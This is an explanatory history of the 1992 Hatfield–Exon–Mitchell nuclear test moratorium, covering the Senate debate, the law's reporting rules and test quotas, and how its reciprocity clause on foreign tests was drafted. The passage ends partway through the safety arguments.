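# The 1992 Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell Nuclear Test Moratorium and Its Reciprocity Clause

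## Why did Congress take up a nuclear test moratorium in 1992?

The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment is a United States law that stopped American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed a small number after that, and barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. This last condition is the reciprocity clause. The amendment is named after three senators: Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon; James Exon, a Democrat from Nebraska; and George Mitchell of Maine, the Democratic majority leader. Congress enacted it as section 507 of the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993, which funded water projects and the Department of Energy. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992.

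By the time President Bush signed the moratorium into law, the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, 928 of them at a site in the Nevada desert, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm. The last test, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992, nine days before the signing, according to a 2003 chronology from the same agency.

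Members of Congress had tried for years to stop nuclear testing and failed each time. By 1992 their position was much stronger because the Soviet Union had dissolved, Russia and France had stopped testing for limited periods, and a decision on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due in 1995.

### What a nuclear test is for

In a typical nuclear weapon, chemical explosive surrounds a plutonium core called the pit. When all the explosive detonates at the same instant, it crushes the pit until a self-sustaining chain reaction begins. To test a device underground, technicians place it in a deep shaft or a tunnel, seal the hole, and fire it while instruments record what happens. The heat vaporises the surrounding rock, which cools into a kind of glass and traps radioactive material. Yield is the energy the explosion releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the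 same amount. A kiloton is 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

American laboratories tested nuclear weapons to develop new designs, check safety, check reliability, and learn how other military equipment stands up to a nuclear explosion. Senators argued over all four purposes on 3 August 1992, in the debate on Hatfield's amendment (Congressional Record, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 1992). Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, said new designs had been the main reason for past tests and noted that the United States had no new warhead in production or development.

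Safety testing deals with accidents such as a fire or crash, which can set off a weapon's chemical explosive and scatter plutonium over a wide area or, far worse, start a nuclear explosion. The government's standard allowed less than one chance in a million that an accident would produce a nuclear yield equal to about four pounds of TNT. In 1988 new calculations suggested that the W-79, an artillery shell American forces kept in West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, did not meet this standard. Underground tests that December and the following February confirmed the fault, according to a 1990 Washington Post article that Richard Bryan of Nevada had printed in the Congressional Record. In December 1990 a House-appointed panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell drew attention to three safety features that much of the arsenal lacked: insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to detonate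 by accident; fire-resistant pits, which contain their plutonium in a fuel fire; and an electrical system that isolates the arming components from lightning and stray current.

A reliability test shows whether an existing warhead still works. Harry Reid, Nevada's other senator, cited the Polaris submarine missile's warhead, which had corroded some years after deployment. A nuclear test showed that the corrosion seriously impaired it. Mitchell replied to such arguments that the country had conducted no reliability tests between 1964 and 1981. Effects tests, the remaining category, expose satellites, communications gear and other systems to a nuclear blast, sometimes at yields below a kiloton.

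The political argument changed once there were no new warhead designs to test. Developing new warheads would always have required more tests, but a government that only wanted to fit three known devices into a few existing warheads could, at least in principle, finish that work and end testing.

### The treaties already in force

By 1992 three treaties limited American nuclear tests without ending them. Medalia explains in *Nuclear Weapons* (2002), a brief written for Congress, that worldwide protest over fallout from the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s, together with the Cuban Missile Crisis, led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground tests remained lawful. The signatories also declared that they sought an end to all test explosions "for all time", words that Levin read to the Senate in 1992.

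The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applies the same limit to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Medalia writes that Jimmy Carter did not pursue ratification of either treaty because he preferred to negotiate a ban on all nuclear explosions, but that he pulled back when agreement seemed near, in response to arguments that the arsenal still needed tests. Ronald Reagan doubted that American monitors could verify compliance with the two treaties, and the United States did not ratify them until 1990.

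The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not limit testing by the established nuclear powers, but it did more than the other three to put a moratorium on the agenda. Its non-nuclear members renounce nuclear weapons, and in article VI the nuclear members promise to negotiate toward an end to the arms race and toward disarmament. By the time of the signing in 1968, the non-nuclear states had made a comprehensive test ban the "litmus test" of that promise, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021), and most review conferences over the next two decades broke down or achieved nothing because of disagreement over a ban. Mitchell told the Senate that in 1990 two proposals for stronger safeguards, including special inspections of undeclared nuclear sites, made no progress because Mexico and other states wanted a ban on further tests. The NPT had an initial term of 25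 years, so in 1995 its members would have to decide how long to extend it. American supporters of a test ban wanted something to show them by then.

### Earlier pauses, and the two that were about to expire

A nuclear test moratorium is a halt in testing that a state adopts by its own decision or law, without a treaty. The first began in late 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks.

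American weapons designers had bad memories of the earlier moratorium. Reid told the Senate that a fatal production accident during the halt led a laboratory to change the high explosive in the W52, the warhead of the Sergeant missile. Scientists were so confident in the new version, based on calculations and non-nuclear experiments, that the government stockpiled it without a nuclear test. The first test, two years after the moratorium ended, showed that it was a dud. Reid also said that the country had lost scientists and had great difficulty starting again. The W52 story is good evidence that calculation could mislead designers in 1960. The claim about lost capacity is harder to believe, since the United States conducted 96 tests in 1962, the highest annual figure that Strom Thurmond of South Carolina cited in the same Congressional Record.

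The Soviet Union alone observed the next pause in testing. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawmakers Ask President to Halt A-Test, Join in Ban* that Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing in August 1985, at first until the end of that year. He asked Reagan to join, but Reagan never responded, according to the Nuclear Museum, which adds that a halt would have stopped work on Reagan's space-based missile defence. About 50 House members and five senators signed a letter urging the President to call off an American test, without success. Gorbachev renewed the halt, which lasted 18 months in all, but the United States did not join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in early 1987.

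Gorbachev halted Soviet tests again on 5 October 1991, for twelve months. (Some accounts, including Medalia's, date this moratorium from October 1990.) The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin kept the moratorium in place. In April 1992 François Mitterrand suspended French tests until the end of the year, apparently to the surprise of the French military. Britain tested its devices at the Nevada site, so an American halt would stop British tests too. That left China, which set off a device of about one megaton (1,000 kilotons) in the first half of 1992.

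Russia's moratorium was due to end in October 1992 and France's in January 1993, and officials in both countries made it plain that the next step depended on Washington. Mitterrand announced on 15 July that France would resume testing in the South Pacific if other nuclear powers did not join its moratorium. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, warned that Russia would be "forced to resume testing next year" if the Americans went on. Levin read both statements into the Congressional Record as reasons to act quickly. Reid, on the other side of the debate, took Yeltsin's order to prepare the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya for two to four explosions a year as proof that the Russians meant to test whatever happened.

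Later events fit Levin's reading somewhat better. On 13 October 1992, eleven days after Bush signed the American law, Russia extended its halt until at least mid-1993, according to the Congressional Research Service chronology. Yeltsin might have done so anyway, but Russia and France had already made their restraint conditional on other countries' restraint before Congress did the same.

### The 1986 bargain

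Many of the members who pushed for a moratorium in 1992 believed that a President had already promised them something close to it. Early in 1986 both chambers supported resolutions urging Reagan to reopen talks on a comprehensive ban. The resolutions were non-binding, as the League of Conservation Voters noted in *Nuclear Test Ban* when it scored the House's later vote, and Reagan did not act on them. The House then added a binding one-year moratorium on tests above one kiloton to a Pentagon spending package, on the condition that the Soviet Union accept on-site verification. The Republican-controlled Senate would agree only to a non-binding request for talks.

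Then Reagan and Gorbachev announced a meeting in Reykjavik. House Democrats feared that Reagan would blame them for undermining it, and they gave in on 10 October 1986, the eve of the summit, the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Democrats Give In to Reagan on Arms Control*. They dropped the moratorium and their demand that Reagan keep observing SALT II, an unratified arms treaty. In return they received a three-page letter, which Reagan signed in Iceland.

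In the letter, Reagan promised to ask the Senate to approve the treaties of 1974 and 1976. Once the verification problems were settled and the treaties ratified, he would propose that the two countries "immediately engage in negotiations" on a step-by-step programme of "limiting and ultimately ending nuclear testing", in parallel with cuts in nuclear weapons. According to a White House (1986) statement of the same day, testing would end only when the United States no longer depended on nuclear deterrence, and after deep arms reductions, better verification and a fairer balance of conventional forces.

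The treaties came into force in December 1990, but no negotiations followed. That September, Ronald Lehman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had assured a Senate committee about the delay, "We are not talking about years." But in April, Energy Secretary James Watkins had written to the committee's chairman, Sam Nunn, that his department saw no further limits that would serve the American interest, if a sheet of quotations in the Alaska Legislature's files quotes him correctly. Congress then passed an amendment requiring a report by February 1992 with a schedule for the talks, but the deadline passed without one. In March, Nunn and two colleagues wrote to Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, to ask when the next steps would come. According to Levin, Scowcroft ruled out any limit beyond current plans and practices in his reply. Bush finally sent the schedule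 in a *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on a Schedule for Resumption* (1992), dated 30 September, two days before he signed section 507.

The sponsors had a strong case that the administration had broken the pledge on timing. "Immediately" cannot reasonably cover almost two years, especially when the administration had no further limits it was willing to discuss. Their case was weaker when they spoke as if Reagan had promised a comprehensive ban, because the White House had made that goal so conditional that a President could keep testing for decades without violating the letter of the pledge. Either way, the House had given up a binding restriction for a promise it could not enforce. It later tried to enforce the promise with a reporting requirement, but the report came late. In August 1992, Mitchell concluded that the administration "must be required to take a pause."

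### Six tests a year

In July 1992 Bush adopted what he later described, in his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), as strict new limits on the purpose, number and yield of American nuclear tests. Senators on both sides of the debate broadly understood this to mean about six tests a year, for safety, for reliability and to make sure that American forces could function after exposure to a nuclear explosion. Reid credited the policy with the cancellation of a test due in September. Mitchell called it "more of the same", and the figures support him, since Thurmond counted six tests in fiscal year 1992, before the limit could have had much effect.

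The policy also had no end date. Scowcroft had told the senators that tests would continue for as long as the United States kept nuclear weapons, whatever other nations did. When the House put a one-year moratorium into its version of the energy and water bill, the White House objected in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1992) that testing kept the nuclear deterrent credible and that a halt would postpone safety improvements. In his signing statement, Bush complained that section 507 would make American tests "dependent on actions by another country" when they ought to depend on American security needs. The moratorium's supporters considered that dependence essential. Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, had told the House in May that Russia and France had stopped testing, "but not George Bush's America" (Congressional Record, 1992).

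By June 1992, a moratorium had majority support in both houses of Congress. On 4 June the House voted 237 to 167 to add a one-year moratorium to the defence bill, and 53 senators had put their names to a similar proposal. Mike Kopetski, the Oregon Democrat who led the effort in the House, told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet collapse had "really forced the deciding votes" (*Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*). The public also seemed to favour a halt, but it had done so for ten years, so public opinion does not explain why Congress acted in 1992. Carroll (1992), a retired admiral who campaigned for a ban, wrote that at least 70 percent of those polled had regularly favoured a halt since 1982. William Cohen, a Maine Republican, warned fellow senators that the answer would change if pollsters mentioned unsafe warheads.

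### Stopping a programme through its budget

The executive branch runs the nuclear weapons programme, but under the Constitution it can spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law. Congress does this through annual bills, to which it can attach conditions. The simplest condition bars an agency from using any of the funds for a particular activity. Without money to drill the shafts or pay the crews, nuclear testing stops, even if the President has full authority to order it. Such a condition is called an appropriations rider, and Spencer (1992) used the word for the test moratorium in *Test Ban?*. The testing money is in the annual energy and water bill because the Department of Energy designs and tests American warheads. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who managed that bill in the Senate, put the amount at $383 million for fiscal year 1993, against a request of about $475 million.

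A rider is also hard to veto because the President has to accept or reject the whole bill. This bill included money for the superconducting super collider, a huge particle accelerator under construction in Texas, a state Bush needed for his reelection. A senior Republican told the Los Angeles Times that the project made a veto politically untenable. The administration had earlier threatened a veto, but it abruptly backed down.

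Had the moratorium reached Bush as a separate bill, he could probably have vetoed it successfully. The Senate had backed it by 68 to 26, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the House majorities were only about 60 percent, at 237 to 167 in June and 224 to 151 on the final provision. Bush signed the larger bill, called section 507 "highly objectionable", and promised to seek new legislation that would allow a modest number of tests. He was out of office by January. A one-year funding ban would have lapsed at the end of the fiscal year, but the drafters had extended this restriction to money from any other act and any later year.

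## What exactly did the law require?

That extension is in subsection (a), the first of eight subsections in section 507 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992). The others set the rules for the nine-month halt, the limited tests of the following 39 months, and the ban that took effect on 1 October 1996.

### A permanent condition on money

Subsection (a) makes federal money available for a test of a "nuclear explosive device" only if the rest of section 507 permits that test. It begins with the word "Hereafter". GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, presumes that a provision in an appropriations act like this one expires with the fiscal years the act covers, unless Congress clearly intended it to be permanent. GAO treats words like "hereafter" as the clearest sign of that intention. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Bills* gives the same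 example.

Exon, one of the amendment's namesakes, seems to have misunderstood how long the restriction would last. In the Congressional Record for the August debate, he describes a one-year measure until Johnston corrects him, saying "it is permanent law." Exon then replies that no Congress can bind a later one. Both statements are true, because the restriction needs no annual renewal but Congress can repeal it with an ordinary act.

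The funding condition in subsection (a) is broader than the bans that follow it. It covers any nuclear explosive device, tested anywhere, while subsections (b), (c) and (f) cover only underground tests of nuclear weapons. Because section 507 permits no tests above ground or under water, subsection (a) also denied money for the tests that the 1963 treaty already prohibited.

### Nine months without exceptions

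Subsection (b) barred underground tests after 30 September 1992 and before 1 July 1993. The halt began with the new fiscal year on 1 October, a day before Bush signed the bill, and had no exception for safety. The House's one-year moratorium would have ended if the former Soviet Union tested, but the final law's nine-month halt would have continued even if Russia had resumed testing.

Johnston objected mainly to the delay in safety work. The White House had told him that it planned three safety tests over those nine months, one per quarter, and he complained that almost 10,000 people at the Nevada site would be "twiddling their thumbs" on full pay. Exon replied that they would be planning the next tests, which takes a long time. Hatfield answered, also in the Congressional Record, that there was no safety programme to delay. He quoted March 1992 testimony by Robert Barker, the Pentagon official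 in charge of atomic energy, that the evidence did not justify changing either the warheads or the propellants of ballistic missiles. That was a good reply about missiles, but as Johnston pointed out, Barker's statement did not cover bombs or cruise missiles.

### The report and the 90-day wait

From 1 July 1993 the President could hold a test only after sending Congress a report and waiting 90 days, and only on a date within the period the report covered. The report was due by 1 March each year, in classified and unclassified versions, and went to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. It had to contain:

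- a schedule for resuming the Nuclear Testing Talks with Russia
- a plan for achieving a multilateral comprehensive test ban by 30 September 1996
- the number and type of warheads that would be in the active stockpile on that date
- for each fiscal year after 1992, the number and type of warheads that the Defense Department would keep outside the active stockpile without sending them for dismantlement
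- the safety features of all these warheads, active and inactive
- a plan for installing modern safety features in active warheads, wherever an analysis of costs and benefits showed that a warhead should have them
- the number and type of tests needed to ensure the safety of the modified warheads
- a schedule for conducting those tests in Nevada

The diplomatic items at the top of the list gave Congress some of the leverage it had lacked since 1986. A President who wanted even one safety test now had to give Congress a plan for ending all tests. But section 507 required only the plan, so if the talks failed or never started, the President could still test up to the limit until the end of September 1996.

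The safety plan also had a gap, because the President had to describe the inactive warheads but did not have to propose improvements to them. The Drell panel had warned against this kind of distinction in the case of the SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers. It wrote that taking unsafe weapons off alert was not enough if the military kept them in reserve.

Congress could stop the tests during the 90 days by passing a joint resolution. Section 507 required it to read "The Congress disapproves the report of the President on nuclear weapons testing". Members could not reject one test and allow the others. A joint resolution normally goes to the President for signature, so opponents would probably have needed a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney nevertheless called the review "yet another roadblock" and the whole amendment "a de facto moratorium"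 in a letter printed in the Congressional Record. He overstated the power of disapproval, since tests could go ahead if Congress did nothing. The reporting duty was the more serious obstacle, because the President could not test at all without a report.

Subsection (g) excludes from the 90-day count any day when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days with a fixed date of return. If the President had sent the first report on 1 March 1993, the wait would have ended on 30 May at the earliest, leaving about a month for recesses before 1 July. A report sent after 2 April would have delayed the first test past 1 July.

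| Date | What section 507 provided |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1992 | The nine-month halt begins |
| 1 March 1993 | The President's first report is due |
| 30 May 1993 | The 90-day wait ends for a report sent on 1 March, if there are no long recesses |
| 1 July 1993 | Earliest lawful test; the first reporting period begins |
| 30 August 1993 | Earliest lawful reliability test, if the President certifies the need on 1 July and there are no long recesses |
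| 30 September 1994 | The first reporting period ends |
| 1 October 1994 to 30 September 1995 | Second reporting period |
| 1 October 1995 to 30 September 1996 | Third reporting period |
| 30 September 1996 | Target date for a multilateral ban; last day for American tests under the quota |
| 1 October 1996 | The ban takes effect, and a foreign test can now lift it |
| 1 January 1997 | The report-and-wait rules of subsection (c) expire |

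### Which weapons the President could test, and why

Subsection (e) allowed tests only of devices that had received modern safety features under the President's plan. Subsection (h) defined a modern safety feature as any one of the three the Drell panel had recommended: insensitive high explosive, a fire-resistant pit, or an enhanced detonation safety system, which protects the arming components from stray current.

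The panel thought insensitive high explosive was perhaps the most important improvement available, but only a quarter of the stockpile had it in 1990, according to Cohen's speech in the Congressional Record. Barely half the stockpile had the enhanced detonation safety system.

The SRAM-A's warhead had none of these features. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with the missiles burned for hours at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The wind was blowing along the length of the aircraft. According to testimony that Cohen read out, a crosswind could have engulfed the aircraft and its missiles in flames.

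Congress wrote a closed list of modern safety features, so a device invented later would not qualify. Richard Bryan raised this objection during the debate. Johnston hoped for "binary" weapons that keep the explosive and the plutonium apart until after launch, but that design would not have qualified on its own.

The limits in subsection (e) also ruled out effects tests and tests of new warhead designs. Cohen noted that safety tests could not also serve as effects tests on communications systems, because their yields were much higher. Energy Secretary Watkins raised a more serious objection, that the President would have no clear authority to order a test to investigate a safety fault discovered by inspectors in an existing warhead.

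Congress made two exceptions. In each reporting period, the President could test the reliability of one weapon that had not received new safety features. To do so, the President had to certify within the first 60 days of the period that the test was "vital to the national security interests of the United States". Congress then had 60 days to disapprove the test by joint resolution. The President could also let Britain conduct one test per period in the United States after determining that it served the national interest. The British exception involved no certification and no separate vote in Congress.

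### Five tests a period, fifteen in all

The report could list no more than five tests for any reporting period and no more than 15 over the four fiscal years from 1993 to 1996. The first of the three reporting periods ran for 15 months, from July 1993 to September 1994, and the other two covered one fiscal year each. The sponsors usually described the limit as five tests a year, but it averaged about 4.6 a year over the 39 months in which tests were lawful, compared with roughly six under Bush's policy.

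A British test counted toward the five. If the President also used the reliability exception every time, the quota worked out as follows.

| | Each reporting period | All three periods |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of tests | 5 | 15 |
| British test | 1 | 3 |
| Reliability test | 1 | 3 |
| Left for safety tests | 3 | 9 |

The table follows the sponsors' reading of the law. Exon told the Senate that a reliability test would count against the limit of five, and Mitchell said that the total could "in no case" exceed five a year or 15 overall. The enacted text is less clear, because it expressly counts the British test toward the maximum but has no similar provision for the reliability test, which it makes an exception to the ordinary limits. A President might therefore have claimed the right to six tests in each period and 18 in all, 12 of them for safety. The sponsors' reading is better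 because they explained the provision to the Senate before the vote and the relevant wording did not change afterwards.

Experts and officials disagreed about whether nine safety tests would be enough. Mitchell said in the Congressional Record that Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, had testified that four tests would be enough to put insensitive high explosive into both Trident submarine warheads. Exon said laboratory experts had told him that 10 to 15 would be more than necessary. Scowcroft wrote that the number was inadequate, but he also wanted to add safety technologies that would not be ready before the cutoff, and a larger quota would not have helped with those. For the improvements Congress named, nine tests look sufficient if Kidder's estimate was even roughly right.

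### Subsection (f), phrase by phrase

Until the end of September 1996, the United States could test only if the President wrote a report, Congress did not block it, and the tests stayed within the quota. If the President did nothing, there would be no tests. After that, subsection (f) banned tests until a foreign state conducted one. The ban would then end unless Congress acted to restore it, so inaction would now allow tests instead of preventing them.

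Subsection (f) is a single sentence: "No underground test of nuclear weapons may be conducted by the United States" after 30 September 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date ...". The wording is the same today in the U.S. Code, where it appears under the heading *Testing of nuclear weapons*.

"A foreign state" means any foreign state, whether or not it is an adversary or its test affects American security. The Senate's version of 3 August named only Russia, but under the enacted text a French test would also release the United States, as would the first test by a country that had never had nuclear weapons. An explosion set off by a terrorist group would not count unless a state was behind it.

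The foreign state must also conduct the test. Preparing a site, announcing a series of explosions, or withdrawing from a treaty is not enough. This makes the trigger narrower than a general judgement that a rival has become threatening, and in principle easier to establish.

The law bars the United States from holding an "underground test of nuclear weapons", but the phrase for the foreign test, "a nuclear test", is broader. The foreign test can take place anywhere, and Congress left out the word "weapons", which could matter if a government described its explosion as peaceful, as India did in 1974. One foreign test of any yield is enough to lift the ban.

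"After this date" refers to 30 September 1996, so only a foreign test on 1 October 1996 or later would lift the American ban. The phrase has no closing date, so a foreign test could lift the ban even thirty years later.

The phrase "at which time" meant that the ban would end as soon as a foreign state tested. The President would not have to report to Congress first or wait 90 days. However, the report-and-wait rules in subsection (c) ran until the end of 1996, three months into the ban, and presumably would have applied to American tests if a foreign state had tested during those months.

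Finally, the prohibition "is lifted", which permits the United States to test but does not require it to. A President who preferred to keep the moratorium could decline to order a test, and Congress could refuse to fund one.

### What subsection (f) leaves out

Section 507 does not define a nuclear test. The Congressional Research Service considers subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction, to fall outside the American moratorium. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, a cosponsor of the amendment, said during the debate that a comprehensive ban need not cover safety tests with a force of a few pounds of TNT or less, because they would be almost impossible to verify. Neither view appears in the law, so it is uncertain whether a very small foreign explosion would lift the ban.

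Subsection (f) also does not name anyone to decide whether a foreign test has taken place. This is rarely in doubt when a government announces a large explosion, but if intelligence agencies disagree over a faint seismic signal, the legal status of American testing depends on a fact that no official is required to determine.

A certification requirement would have solved part of this problem, and the Congressional Record shows that Cohen proposed one on the Senate floor. Under his version, the President could have lifted the ban by certifying either that another country had tested and that its test harmed American security or threatened American nonproliferation goals, or that a weapon needed more tests to receive a modern safety feature. Congress adopted none of this in subsection (f). The omission is odd because subsection (e) requires a formal certification, followed by a 60-day wait,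 for a single reliability test, while subsection (f) allows the whole ban to end without either.

The ban as enacted does not include Cohen's safety exception, so a dangerous fault in an American warhead would not free the President to test. Cheney called it "irresponsible" to assume that no such fault would appear after September 1996. A foreign test would lift the ban, even if it had no bearing on the American arsenal.

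The law does not require the American response to be proportionate to the foreign test. Congress limited the number and purpose of tests before the deadline, but it set no such limits on testing after a foreign test, apart from those in the reporting rules, which expired at the end of 1996. One small explosion by a new nuclear state would let the United States conduct any number of tests, including for new warheads, up to the 150-kiloton ceiling in the 1974 treaty. Congress could have permitted one American test for each foreign one, or only tests in response to a specific military development.

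The law also has no provision for restoring the ban once it is lifted. If a country tested once in 1997, apologised, and joined a treaty against all further tests, the American ban would remain lifted. Congress would have to pass a new law to restore it, which the President could veto.

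## How did the reciprocity clause get into the law?

Congress arrived at the wording of subsection (f) between June and September 1992. The House began with a one-year halt that would end if a former Soviet republic tested. The first draft of the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment dropped that condition and would have banned American tests after September 1996 whatever other countries did. Hatfield restored a condition on 3 August, the day the Senate voted, after William Cohen objected that an unconditional ban would give away American leverage. The new condition named only Russia, but by the time the bill reached Bush it covered any "foreign state".

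### A one-year halt that depended on Moscow

On 4 June, the House voted 237 to 167 to add the Kopetski amendment to the defence bill. The amendment would have stopped American tests for a year. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992), the halt would end if the President certified that any former Soviet republic had tested a nuclear weapon during that year. Naming all the republics made sense because the Soviet Union had left test sites in both Russia and Kazakhstan.

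The House included a similar halt to nuclear testing in its energy and water bill. In the Senate, Hatfield and Mitchell had their own bill, S. 2064, which 53 senators supported. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut said in the Congressional Record that it would have suspended tests for a year unless Russia tested in that time.

In all these texts the condition applied to a short moratorium, so its wording made little difference. If Russia had tested after four months, the United States could have resumed testing eight months early, but the moratorium would have expired even if nobody tested.

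The Senate Appropriations Committee responded to the House with a condition that had nothing to do with other countries. It barred spending the year's money on any test unless the President certified in advance that the test was for safety and served the national interest. Johnston presented this as a moratorium on everything except safety tests. Mitchell called it a "pseudomoratorium" because Bush had already declared that testing was in the national interest and would simply certify each test. Mitchell was right by Johnston's own figures, since Johnston understood that the government planned four or five tests that year, all but one for safety. The committee's text would therefore have stopped about one test.

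### The draft of 3 August

Exon opposed a plain one-year halt. He thought staff at the Nevada site would take it as the first step toward closing the site, and that many would leave. His subcommittee had drafted a gradual phase-out of testing instead, but the full Armed Services Committee could not agree on one. On 31 July the sponsors combined the two ideas into a shorter version of Hatfield's moratorium followed by Exon's phase-out.

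The Senate debated the result the following Monday. Johnston, who was managing the bill, said he had not seen the amendment before that afternoon. Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, complained that a one-year moratorium had turned within 72 hours into a permanent programme for all American testing.

Subsection (f) of this draft barred underground tests after 30 September 1996, without exception. The House and the sponsors of S. 2064 had attached a reciprocity clause to a one-year halt, but this draft had none, although reciprocity would matter far more in a ban with no end date.

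The sponsors described their own text differently. Mitchell told the Senate that the American testing programme would end on that date. Exon, who spoke before anyone had changed the draft, said that the ban would apply "provided Russia does not test beyond this date as well". The drafters may have left out something the sponsors had agreed to on Friday. Or Exon's office may have corrected his speech afterwards, since senators may edit their remarks before the Congressional Record prints them. Early in the debate, before Cohen took the floor, Hatfield said that he was willing to change the 1996 provision to satisfy "the Senator from Maine", so he and Cohen had probably already discussed the matter in private.

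### Cohen's objection

Cohen was willing to use American tests as a bargaining counter. He had told the Armed Services Committee that American testing affected both the talks with Moscow and the effort to win other countries over to nonproliferation, and he thought it fair to complain that the administration had neglected those talks. But he objected to a fixed end date. If the United States promised to stop in 1996 under any circumstances, he said, it would "lose the leverage to encourage the very objective we all want", which was to keep other nations from acquiring nuclear weapons. A government that knows the Americans will stop has no reason to give anything in return, and it can test without causing them to resume.

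To support this, Cohen recalled the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze. The Soviet Union was then deploying SS-20 missiles in Eastern Europe, and a freeze would have prevented the United States from stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Because Congress rejected the freeze, Cohen argued, the United States could deploy the Pershings and then bargain away both kinds of missile.

The comparison fits Russia better than the countries Cohen had in mind. Moscow wanted the Pershings gone, so the United States could trade their removal for concessions. It is less clear that a government seeking its first bomb would have conceded anything to stop explosions in Nevada. Johnston, who shared Cohen's doubts about the amendment, told the Senate that an American cutoff in 1996 would not affect Pakistan.

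Two other critics noticed the same gap. Richard Bryan said that self-imposed restraint made no sense if the purpose was to gain leverage over countries that might test. In a statement recommending a veto, Energy Secretary Watkins complained that the cutoff "makes no allowance for testing activities in other countries".

Mitchell expected the fixed date to have the opposite effect. He was confident that the United States would do all it could to make other countries stop testing, because the law would end its own tests in 1996. While Cohen was thinking about pressure on foreign governments, Mitchell wanted to press an American administration that had put off negotiations for years. An exception for foreign tests would give Cohen some of what he wanted, and Mitchell would give up little because the administration would still face a ban in 1996 if it did nothing.

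Later that afternoon Hatfield changed the draft so that the ban would hold "unless Russia conducts a nuclear test after this date". He said this should go some way toward meeting the objection, "if not completely".

It did not satisfy Cohen, who had been talking about would-be nuclear states in general. He asked for "a more comprehensive statement" and proposed the presidential certification described above, which covered harmful tests by any country as well as the need to install a safety feature. Cohen's wording covered more countries than Hatfield's but fewer of their tests, and it specified that the president would decide. The House had also relied on a presidential certification in June. Hatfield did not take up the proposal.

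Hatfield did accept another of Cohen's corrections. The draft had called for safety improvements only to warheads with no modern safety features, so a warhead with one of the three features could not have received the other two. Hatfield struck out that restriction. The Senate accepted both changes without objection or a vote.

### The argument from proliferation

The sponsors defended the amendment mainly as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Exon argued that a new nuclear state needs at least a few tests before it can rely on its weapons, so a worldwide ban would hold it back. Mitchell argued that American tests gave other governments an excuse, and said that North Korea frequently pointed to them in defending its own policy.

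Mitchell also pointed out an inconsistency. The administration had told Congress that American restraint in testing would not influence anyone, but when Bush formally ended the production of nuclear material for weapons, he said he wanted to encourage countries in the Middle East and South Asia to do something similar.

Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island made a more specific argument, about a conference on nuclear weapons in South Asia that the United States had proposed with Russia, China, India and Pakistan. India refused to attend until the three larger powers stopped testing nuclear weapons, stopped building new ones and promised never to use them first. American tests were therefore an obstacle, although ending them would have met only one of India's three demands.

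Opponents thought all this naive. Harry Reid asked whether anyone believed that Saddam Hussein would have given up his nuclear programme if the United States had stopped testing. He said that India and Pakistan feared each other and China. Domenici put into the Congressional Record a Washington Times article by Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They wrote that political motives and regional fears, not American tests, drove the nuclear ambitions of Iraq, Libya and Algeria.

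Alan Cranston of California supported the amendment, but his view of the Gulf War undercut Exon's point about new nuclear states. Cranston believed that fear of nuclear retaliation had kept Saddam Hussein from firing chemical weapons at Israel, even though Israel had never tested a bomb or admitted to having one. If Cranston was right, a country can deter its enemies without testing nuclear weapons.

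The proliferation argument was more convincing when applied to the established nuclear powers. Russia and France had said they would resume testing if the United States kept testing. Pell cited reports that China, which conducted about one test a year, might stop if the other four did, because it did not want to be the only outsider. These three governments were the most likely to base their testing decisions on what the United States did. Hatfield's August condition named only one of them.

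### The argument from safety

Johnston spent most of his time on accidents. He put into the Congressional Record the Defense Department's summaries of 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None of them caused a nuclear explosion, and the department counted only two that scattered nuclear material widely, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. Johnston said the country had been lucky. He told the Senate that when a B-52 broke up over North Carolina in 1961, the fall set off five of the six safety devices on one of its bombs.

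Cohen also cited the Drell panel's estimate that cleaning up after a plutonium accident would cost half a billion dollars or more, about as much as a year of testing. He said that an explosion at the Trident submarine base in Washington State could cause thousands of additional cancer deaths. But the estimate he quoted, from Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who favoured a test ban, was "anywhere from 20 to 2,000".

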